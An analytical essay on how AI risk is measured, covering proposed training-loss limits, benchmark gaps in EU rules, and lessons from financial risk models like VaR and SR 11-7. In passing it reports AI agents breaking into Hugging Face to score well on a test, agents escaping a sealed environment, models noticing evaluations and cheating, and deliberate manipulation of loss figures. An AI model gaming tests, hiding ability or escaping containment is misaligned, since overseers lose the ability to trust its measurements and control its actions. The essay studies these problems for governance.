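Training loss, unlike a count of operations, reflects better methods as well as more chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave the correct token a probability of 50% at one position and 25% at another, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

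OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's essay, reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more abilities of that importance at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

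*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross the first until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. That milestone could be a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning, because Pachocki expects existing ways of checking models to get worse. Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities will come next and says developers may not be testing for them. That is a good argument for a general measure, though a jump at 0.76 is weak evidence for another at 0.70.

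Training loss has advantages as a trigger for rules. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could tell in advance that it was approaching a limit. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss to computing power because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

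### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
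|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A training loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also scored differently, at 130, 133 and 140, despite having almost the same loss.

The scores for the reasoning models are close to the public ones on Epoch AI's own index, which are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. Epoch AI says the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that pace, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals more than a year of progress. The points may not be equal steps in ability, as Lewis objected, but that does not affect the ranking of o3 above GPT-4.5.

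A few pairs of models cannot show how much a limit would slow progress overall. Ivanov tried to estimate this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

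Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies under a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, and then progress at a fixed loss would be faster than in these data. Some developers of downloadable models train them on the output of stronger ones, which can improve a model's answers without lowering its loss much, but companies at the frontier have fewer stronger models to copy.

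### Ways to move the number

Companies cannot compare their published losses directly, because each measures loss on its own code. Even if they used the same text, they would have to agree on the unit. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any limit.

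This problem is straightforward to solve. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in tokens, and an independent body could keep a secret set of texts for testing every company's models. Testing on code, web pages or other text made little difference in Ivanov's data, which counts against critics' worry that OpenAI's curve exaggerates progress because newer models train on more code.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on normal English is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this at once, but a company could do something less obvious, such as training the model to predict several tokens at a time or adding data that raises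 its loss on the test. The company might also have good technical reasons for either change, so the inspector could not easily call it cheating.

Kaplan thinks such changes could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company would want a bad score, as it would on tests of dangerous abilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and train the model a little more to see whether hidden ability comes back. For example, a little training on text containing the letter Z should quickly restore it. But auditors would need deep access to the company, and needing this much checking makes the loss a less simple measure.

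### How companies would respond to a limit

A company that cannot lower its models' training loss further can still improve them through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", because models can learn to pursue the reward in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

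While a limit is in force, companies could also keep looking for better pretraining methods and save them for later. If efficiency tripled in that time, a company could use the whole gain in its first run after the limit ended. Someone could steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too, but compliance with that limit would be much harder to check than a training loss.

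They still support a limit on loss. They think delay is useful even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, and that a weak standard gives companies something to improve. They want an independent body to judge whether companies comply, which Pachocki's essay does not provide for. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses will want to know that its rivals are pausing too.

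Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are harder to measure, as Anthropic found when it surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6.

Pachocki had already proposed using other measurements and had named advances outside pretraining as a problem, so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but a weak one against using loss as one of several limits, because a company would then have to stop at whichever limit it reached first.

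### Benchmarks as evidence in Europe

The EU has gone furthest in writing benchmarks into law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use them to decide whether a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists abilities and tendencies they should consider, including the ability to help with biological weapons or evade human oversight, and the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact.

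In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well common benchmarks cover that list. They read the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks the companies reported, and chose six for closer study, including MMLU and a test of social bias. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was not in those documents, but they included it to see whether a newer test did better. They then used a language model to sort 194,955 questions by the abilities and tendencies in the code, and checked its results against a sample of 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

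On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, which are the abilities that matter most if people lose control of an AI system.

The zeros are less surprising than they sound because the study left out coding benchmarks, which come closer to testing AI development, and nearly all the questions it kept have short answers. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question about self-replication doesn't show that a model can replicate itself. The total also includes questions that aren't part of the tests. MMLU accounts for 115,700 of the questions, but its actual test has about 14,000, and most of the others are practice questions for training. The study shows convincingly that the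 benchmarks companies most often advertise provide almost no information about loss of control, but it doesn't show that no tests for it existed.

Some benchmarks did exist, including RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute had released in April 2025. It tests parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. Since then, METR and Anthropic have tested models on AI research tasks, and the cyber ranges test the skills a model would need to break out of a company's network. Under the code, companies can also use methods other than benchmarks, including simulated attacks and trials with people.

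These newer tests only partly fill the gap. Models have already passed many of Anthropic's research tasks, and a test of the skills for escaping supervision does not show whether a model would use them. Regulators also need an agreed score at which a duty begins. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed American framework, says that measures of loss of control and of AI improving itself "do not yet exist". This slightly overstates the problem, since some measures exist, but none that a regulator could enforce.

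California may soon need such a measure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations the state published in November. They call for safety standards for all AI developers, an emergency power to shut models down, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Unlike standards that apply to everyone, a cap needs a threshold, and nobody has agreed on how to measure that use of AI.

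### The case for crude triggers

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but it is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate in an afternoon how many operations a training run uses. The method also stays usable as models improve, whereas AISI's hardest cyber range stopped being a useful test.

A count of operations also leaves less room for persuasion. Anthropic could go back to some of the staff in its Opus 4.6 survey and later redefine the threshold, but discussion could not reduce a training run from 2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25. Some questions would remain, such as whether to count synthetic data. Neither law adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic, although Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips can perform 4.4 times as many operations in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. But an inspector with records of the chips and the running time could settle most disputes.

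A rule with milder consequences can use a cruder trigger. If crossing 10^25 training operations only obliges a company to notify a regulator and test its model, including a harmless model does little damage, and the tests can correct the mistake. Training compute is good enough for this kind of rule. A rule that makes a company stop training needs better evidence, because a mistake could cost billions of dollars or push work towards a riskier method. Training loss might be good enough for a temporary pause if companies used it with other measures and let outsiders check it.

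Even a crude trigger needs regular updates. If training efficiency triples in a year, California would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^25 to keep covering models of the same ability. OFHEO had no routine for such updates, but SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation.

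Lowering the threshold would eventually bring in many small developers. California could instead apply its reporting duties to every advanced model from a company that has ever trained one with more than 10^26 operations. If Mythos or Fable exceeded that threshold, the duties would also cover the smaller Claude models, and the state would not have to measure how capable each of them is. A new company that built a strong model with less compute would still not be covered, so the state would need some other way to find it.

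## Where the comparison with finance holds and where it fails

One comparison between AI and the 2008 crisis is about debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the bank counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments missing from big technology companies' books. But these companies could borrow too much even if every benchmark were perfect, so the comparison is not evidence about whether AI tests are reliable.

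TinyFish, an AI company, compares the benchmarks that businesses use to judge AI agents with Value-at-Risk (VaR), a risk model used by banks. The 1996 rules required stress tests as well as VaR, but only VaR gave banks a single daily number they could put in board reports. TinyFish says that bankers gradually came to treat that number as the risk itself, and that people are tempted to treat benchmark scores the same way.

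Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls the problem facing AI regulators "structurally analogous" to the one bank regulators faced before 2008. Mehta mainly worries that assessors, who review one model at a time, may miss a danger building up at several companies at once. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the policy writer Dean Ball has likened private certification of AI developers to bank supervision. An unsigned web page, *Historical Failures in Quantified Risk Management*, offers one-line lessons for AI from VaR and 2008.

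Put as an argument, the comparison has five premises:

1. Important decisions rest on a few numbers.
2. The numbers leave out things that matter.
3. Many assessors leave out the same things.
4. Acting on the numbers makes the omissions worse.
5. The numbers crowd out other evidence.

If all five premises are true, people will be more confident about a danger than they should be, and many of them will be wrong at the same time. The premises don't determine whether the numbers will understate or overstate the danger.

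### Decisions that rest on a few numbers

Regulators used VaR directly in the formula for banks' capital requirements, and many fund managers could buy only securities with a high enough rating. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is a weaker example than it looks, because a simpler legal minimum usually required more capital than the test did. Passing the test therefore mattered mostly as reassurance.

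Thresholds for training compute are the closest equivalent in AI, because in California the number of operations used in training determines which models the law covers. Benchmarks may gain a similar role. Eriksson and colleagues expect them to be central to enforcing the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

METR's curve has influenced opinion more than formal decisions. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole technology world seems to be waiting for the next update to one graph. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025". Anthropic did base its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 on a few numbers, but the main one came from a survey because the model had already passed most of the tests.

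### Omissions large enough to matter

Every number leaves something out, so the second premise matters only where the omission could change a decision. The economist John Kay thinks it often can. In *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* (2015), he argues that extreme outcomes usually come from "off-model" events, which the model did not cover, and much less often from events it rated extremely unlikely.

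S&P assumed that an AAA layer of a CDO had a 0.008% chance of defaulting within three years. Suppose an investor saw a 5% chance that S&P's model was wrong and the real probability was 50%, but otherwise accepted that figure. The overall chance of default would be about 2.5%, some 300 times S&P's figure, and nearly all of it would come from the possibility that the model was wrong.

In OFHEO's stress test, updating the model and adding the missing variables raised the estimated loss from 0.51% to 3.70%, easily enough to change the decision. By contrast, accounting for failed human attempts barely changed METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double. But the time horizons themselves depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. A safety argument that used the software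 figure for such work would be badly wrong.

### Shared blind spots

The main rating agencies made nearly the same assumption about how often mortgage securities would fail together, and investors had few alternatives. According to a history from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, American regulators officially recognised only four more agencies over 25 years, and mergers left just the original three by the end of 2000. Banks' VaR estimates varied more, as the very different records of Bank of America and UBS show, but their models shared the assumption that other firms would act independently.

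AI assessors use more varied methods than those in finance do. METR times people on tasks, the UK AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, and Anthropic has surveyed its staff. But assessors increasingly use AI models for checking. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack that copies of the same model had taken part in, and Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it.

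If five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If all five rely on the same AI model to read the results, and a flaw in that model causes the errors, the chance is 20%. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a similar warning about AI agents in finance. Financial stability depends on most failures being independent, and agents built on the same model can fail together.

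### Whether using a number makes it worse

The evidence for the fourth premise is strongest in banking. Low value-at-risk (VaR) estimates allowed banks to take larger positions, and German banks estimated lower default risk for the same borrowers when those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. The evidence is weak for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because the credit scores on their new loans fell only slightly.

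In AI, using a test can plausibly spoil it. METR pointed out in its January note that developers can train models on almost any task that a program can grade, and that they train heavily on such tasks. Test designers therefore struggle to avoid overestimating what models can do in real work. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because the topics of METR's tasks are public, a company could inflate its models' time horizons without meaning to.

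AI developers have more mixed incentives than banks, which nearly always gained from a low estimate of risk. A developer wants high scores to attract customers but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and sometimes the same coding test is used for both purposes. The move to reinforcement learning has weakened thresholds based on training compute, but companies had good technical reasons for it, so it is poor evidence that they were trying to evade the thresholds.

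The Hugging Face break-in is a more direct example. Agents attacked a real company largely to score well on a test, so the test helped cause the kind of harm such tests are supposed to warn about.

### Whether numbers crowd out other evidence

TinyFish's account fits VaR's role in the capital rules, but the history of CDOs shows that it needs correcting, because a number can displace better evidence even when the experts who use it don't believe it. Several modellers openly distrusted the Gaussian copula but used it because other banks did.

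AI companies have partly looked beyond test results. When its tests stopped working, Anthropic looked for other evidence, and it later gave METR access to confidential records for an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

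The public was left mainly with a figure. Newsroom America summarised the assessment as a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In this case confidentiality kept the rest of the evidence from the public, and more modesty about numbers would not have prevented that.

### Records of past losses

Lenders have centuries of records of bad debts, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It notes that engineers in other safety fields usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of what causes accidents, whereas frontier AI labs have benchmarks.

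Financial crises are rare too, so this difference is smaller than it seems. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. A century of records from one such country would include two or three crisis years, and each crisis differs in its details. Banks therefore had very little data about the days that could ruin them, even though they had plenty about ordinary days.

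Finance has a clearer advantage in checking its estimates afterwards. A bank can compare VaR with its results about 250 times a year. Anthropic can check its judgment of Opus 4.6 in a similar way, because its staff use the model every day. But months without an attack are only weak evidence for an assessor's claim that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, since perhaps nobody tried. Insurers face the same difficulty with terrorism, and the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for a similar exercise on the most severe AI risks.

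Mehta favours the comparison with banking but also lists ways in which it fails. Auditors cannot check AI capability on a balance sheet, and no market constantly reprices the risk of dealing with an AI company. Capabilities change within weeks or months, while a credit cycle takes years. A central bank can lend to a failing financial system, but no institution could do anything comparable if a dangerous AI system spread out of control.

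The absence of market prices for AI risk may be the least important difference from finance, because the price of insurance against bank defaults gave no warning in 2007 either. The lack of a rescuer is much more serious. The failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test was recoverable because the Treasury could put $187.5 billion into the two companies.

Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and buffers modelled on bank rules would make AI regulation look rigorous and so provide "false assurance". Mehta replies that regulators should treat the new measures as estimates to test in pilot exercises. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but the objection would still apply if a regulator used the measures before anyone had tested them.

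This could happen with one of Mehta's proposed measures, which multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, so a powerful model in a sealed environment scores almost zero. In July, OpenAI believed its agents were in such an environment. Mehta would set a minimum value for reach so that sealed models never count as free of risk, but somebody would still have to choose that value.

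### Reassurance and alarm

Banks' numbers mostly reassured people, while AI curves often alarm them. Coast FM reported that METR's results in February turned the mood from "feverish to panicked". In November, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, and the conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds.

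*Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) argues that nervousness about the financing of AI can be protective, and that the time to worry is when everyone has built their plans around something they think is completely safe. By the same reasoning, the detailed criticism that METR's curve attracted within a year of its publication is some comfort. By contrast, Frame and colleagues rebuilt OFHEO's reassuring stress test only after the companies had failed.

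The contrast is partly between trend lines, which tend to alarm people, and tests that clear a model for release, which tend to reassure them. A company can be worried by METR's curve and still take comfort from a survey result of 0 out of 16. The financial cases are most relevant to the release tests.

Some critics think people are too quick to treat benchmark gains as signs of danger. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from METR's time horizons. METR paid hourly wages to the people it timed, with bonuses for speed, but Witkin thinks most had more to gain by working slowly. About a third of the groups of longer tasks that Witkin could check had public solutions, which models may have memorised. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR's error bars for the trend also left out uncertainty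 about the human times.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours, but they cast much less doubt on the trend. The models METR tested later completed far longer tasks, and plausible errors in the human times barely change the trend's slope. One reader replied to Witkin that the useful question is how much the graph should change someone's mind, and asked critics to make concrete predictions.

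In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work, so people who rely on benchmarks consistently overestimate AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

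Their argument is stronger for economic effects than for deliberate harm. A law firm has to change how it works before AI can do much of its business, but a hacker needs only a model that works. In July, models broke into a real company without anyone asking them to. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor has since welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

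Tests with alarming results can also be poor science. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly work against their users. The institute found that many of these tests relied on "anecdotal evidence" and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

### Models that know about the test

Unlike a mortgage under review by a rating agency, an AI model might behave better because someone is testing it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to notice when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

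Strategic behaviour makes assessment harder in AI than it did in finance, where it came from the people around the loans. Bankers used S&P's own software to design securities that would get high ratings, but an investigator who suspected this could still go back to the mortgages and check the borrowers' incomes. An AI evaluator has no equally passive record to check, because the model under suspicion writes both the answers and the reasoning that explains them. The agents in the July test had read the paper about their benchmark and planned around the scorer they expected.

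### Evaluators who publish their doubts

In METR's January note, one of the main researchers behind the curve complained that many people overstate its precision, and admitted to having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. The researcher also warned about a well-known forecast that uses the curve to predict when AI will automate coding, because changing one poorly measured assumption can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050. Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration it had found might not extend to work that is hard to check. Kinniment and colleagues put the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November update.

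This candour is valuable, but financial institutions showed some of it too. The Basel Committee listed the weaknesses of VaR in the same year it wrote VaR into the capital rules. Alexander and Ahmad report in *Ratings under fire* that by late 2006 all three big rating agencies had warned about recent subprime mortgages. Yet many of the downgrades came only from July 2007 onwards, after several large hedge funds had collapsed.

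Publishing doubts about a measurement helps if they change the number or the decision. METR has a fairly good record, since it marked its longest measurements as unreliable and then built harder tasks. Anthropic's record on Opus 4.6 is mixed, because it wrote with more confidence in the risk report than in the system card.

### If the models were a secondary cause

The most serious objection to the lesson from 2008 is that faulty risk models did not cause the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann trace almost every financial crisis since 1763 to the same three weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush to the safest assets under stress, and too little knowledge of who is in trouble. VaR did not exist for most of that time. The *Turner Review* also blamed global imbalances, in which countries with large trade surpluses invested their savings abroad, helping to push down interest rates and leading investors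 to seek higher returns.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks better mathematics would have prevented the crisis, but the models and the borrowing were closely connected. Under the VaR rules, some banks held capital for market risk equal to 1% of their trading assets or less. A bank holding 0.5% would lose all of that capital if those assets fell in value by 0.5%. High ratings also let banks hold mortgage securities with little capital. Without these models, banks might have found another way to borrow too much, as they had found ways around the simpler rules of 1988, but they could not have presented the borrowing as measured and approved.

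The comparison with finance still supports a narrower lesson, that a misleading number can allow a danger with other causes to grow and can weaken the position of people who want to stop it. In AI, those other causes would include competition between developers and poor security, and a better benchmark would not remove either. For example, a perfectly accurate ExploitGym score would not have repaired the shared software service through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

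### The seven cases

Heavy losses exposed the errors in finance, while outside reviews, newer models or company disclosures exposed most of those in the AI cases. Of the four AI cases, only the Hugging Face break-in centres on actual damage.

| Case | Number used | What it left out | Who relied on it | Which way it erred | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' VaR | Loss that a bank should exceed on 1% of days | Size of the worst losses; effects of banks on one another | Banks and their regulators | Reassured | Trading losses in 2007 and 2008 |
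| AAA ratings | Grade based on estimated defaults | How closely mortgage securities would fail together | Investors, banks and regulators | Reassured, most severely for CDOs | Defaults and write-downs |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress test | Capital needed to survive ten bad years | New loans; changes in borrowers' behaviour | The regulator, Congress and investors | Reassured | Government takeover, then a reconstruction by economists |
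| METR's curve | Task length at 50% success, and its doubling time | Messy work and judgment | Forecasters, journalists and developers | Both ways: too high for much office work, while the early trend was too slow | Company data and newer models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 16 employees | Probabilities below 50%; partial automation | Anthropic | Too certain, though probably right | METR's review |
| Cybersecurity tests | Success rates in simulated attacks | Containment, and cooperation between agents | Developers and governments | Mostly reassured: earlier failures hid how soon models would succeed | Newer models, and detection by Hugging Face |
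| Legal triggers | Operations used in training | Better methods, and computing power used to answer | Lawmakers in the EU and California | Too low for efficient models | Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 |

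## Better numbers: model validation and estimates of harm

One response to these failures is to measure risk better. People can usually find and fix the faults in a bad estimate, and if they discard it, they still have to judge the risk, often with less information. For example, updating the old parameters in the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have more than tripled the forecast loss.

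After the crisis, American bank regulators told banks in detail how to check their models. Some AI researchers now examine benchmarks in a similar way, and others try to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm.

### SR 11-7

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The full text is in its attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Under the guidance, a method can count as a model even if all its inputs are expert opinions, as long as it produces a quantitative estimate. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees might well have qualified as a model under this definition.

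In model validation, people who did not build a model check it and have the authority to reject it. Under SR 11-7, these validators had three main jobs. They checked whether the theory, data and assumptions behind the model's design suited its purpose. They monitored the model in use, because products, customers and markets change. They also compared its results with what happened, as banks do when they backtest VaR.

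The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on approving a model, and no influence if managers can ignore them. The guidance also warned that people who use a model seldom question a result that benefits them. Anthropic's survey had this weakness, because the company followed up only with the employees whose answers counted against its conclusion.

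When a bank had too little data to validate a model, it had to tell the managers who relied on the results and add other controls, such as limits on how they could use the model. A deliberately pessimistic number was not always enough, because even an extreme point on the wrong distribution of losses could be too low.

### JPMorgan's loss in 2012

Nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase, a bank with a reputation for good risk management, ignored much of it. In *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter to regulators, Senator Carl Levin described the findings of the Senate investigation he chaired.

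The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In early 2012 the office's London traders were using credit derivatives to bet on whether companies would run into financial trouble. The face value of their portfolio tripled in three months, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. By December the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion, although credit markets had been fairly calm.

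For four days in a row in January, the office exceeded its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank. Months earlier, it had asked one of its analysts, Patrick Hagan, for a new VaR model that would give lower results. Staff rushed the model through approval, expecting it to cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. On the model's first day, VaR fell by 50%, which gave the traders room to buy billions of dollars more in derivatives. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and mistakes in the data and formulas made the risk look smaller. In May the bank went back to the old model, and the office's VaR nearly doubled.

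The argument for replacing the old model was reasonable. Hagan told investigators that losses should have exceeded its VaR on at least 5 days in 100, but that the bank had not had one such day in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and days were independent, the chance of no such day in 250 trading days would be about three in a million, so its estimates were probably too high for that year. But a year of results for the whole bank was weak evidence about one portfolio that was about to triple. SR 11-7 recommended testing an old model and its replacement against the same outcomes. When the Senate investigators compared the two afterwards, they found that the old one was much more accurate.

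The bank had another warning at the end of February. A separate model, which estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe stress, put the office's possible loss at $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure from seven weeks before. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage", but it showed that the portfolio had become far more dangerous before the traders made very large purchases in the second half of March. Levin goes too far in treating the closeness of this figure to the final loss as proof that the model was accurate, because a loss that should occur in only the worst 1% of stressed years ought not to happen in a calm one.

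The OCC found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own validation group had rejected. The bank had used another model for several years without approval, because the developers never supplied the documents the group asked for and the group did not take the matter to senior management. The OCC concluded that the group lacked "stature".

The office also wanted low estimates because they would reduce capital requirements. In December 2011 its head of credit trading proposed cutting risk-weighted assets, the total on which those requirements are based, by about $7 billion through changes to models and only $2 billion through changes to what the office owned. Levin proposed giving banks less freedom over their models and favouring standard ones.

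### The replacement in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main parts of validation and still says that the people who challenge a model should have expertise, independence and standing. But it is much less demanding. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing vary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

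The new guidance also accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with extra attention to the model's limitations. JPMorgan's traders could easily have claimed such a need in January 2012.

For now, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, including a bank's own chatbot, and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG, the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. Although the guidance was never meant for AI benchmarks, the 2011 principles are still a good checklist for them.

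### The checklist applied to a benchmark

Take a benchmark of hacking tasks that a developer uses to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Principle in SR 11-7 | What it would mean for the benchmark | Whether assessors can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Name the decision that the score will inform | Yes |
| Sound design | Show that the tasks resemble the attacks that matter | Partly, because experts disagree about the resemblance |
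| Continuing monitoring | Look for leaked answers, saturation and better supporting software | Yes, though the benchmark may not last long |
| Effective challenge | Let independent people reject the conclusion before release | In principle, but they rarely have this power |
| Comparison with outcomes | Compare predicted harm with actual harm | Only for common and visible harms |

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision shows that effective challenge has progressed but is still incomplete. METR had the skill to find serious faults in the survey and correct the argument, but it had no power to stop the release. It published its findings in May, three months after Anthropic released the model.

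Comparison with outcomes is the hardest requirement to meet when the harm is a rare disaster. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should still give the higher one a 48% chance. By then AI models would also have changed so much that the result would be of little use in estimating the risk from the next model.

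Banks face a milder version of this problem with long-range forecasts. SR 11-7 told them to watch for signs of error soon after they began using a model, but not to treat these as a substitute for the full comparison. An assessor who thinks a new model will help criminals write malware could similarly predict how many cases security firms will report in the next three months. A wrong prediction would be a reason to doubt the assessor's larger claims, though a right one would not prove them.

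An assessor estimating the worst harms is like a bank that lacks the data to validate its model. By the standards of SR 11-7, a developer in this position should tell decision-makers that nobody has checked the estimate against real outcomes, and keep some safeguards that do not depend on it.

### Scoring the benchmarks

Assessors can at least check a benchmark for known faults. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present a scoring system for this, BenchRisk, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They went through the public documents of 26 well-known benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, along with 196 steps that benchmark designers can take against these faults.

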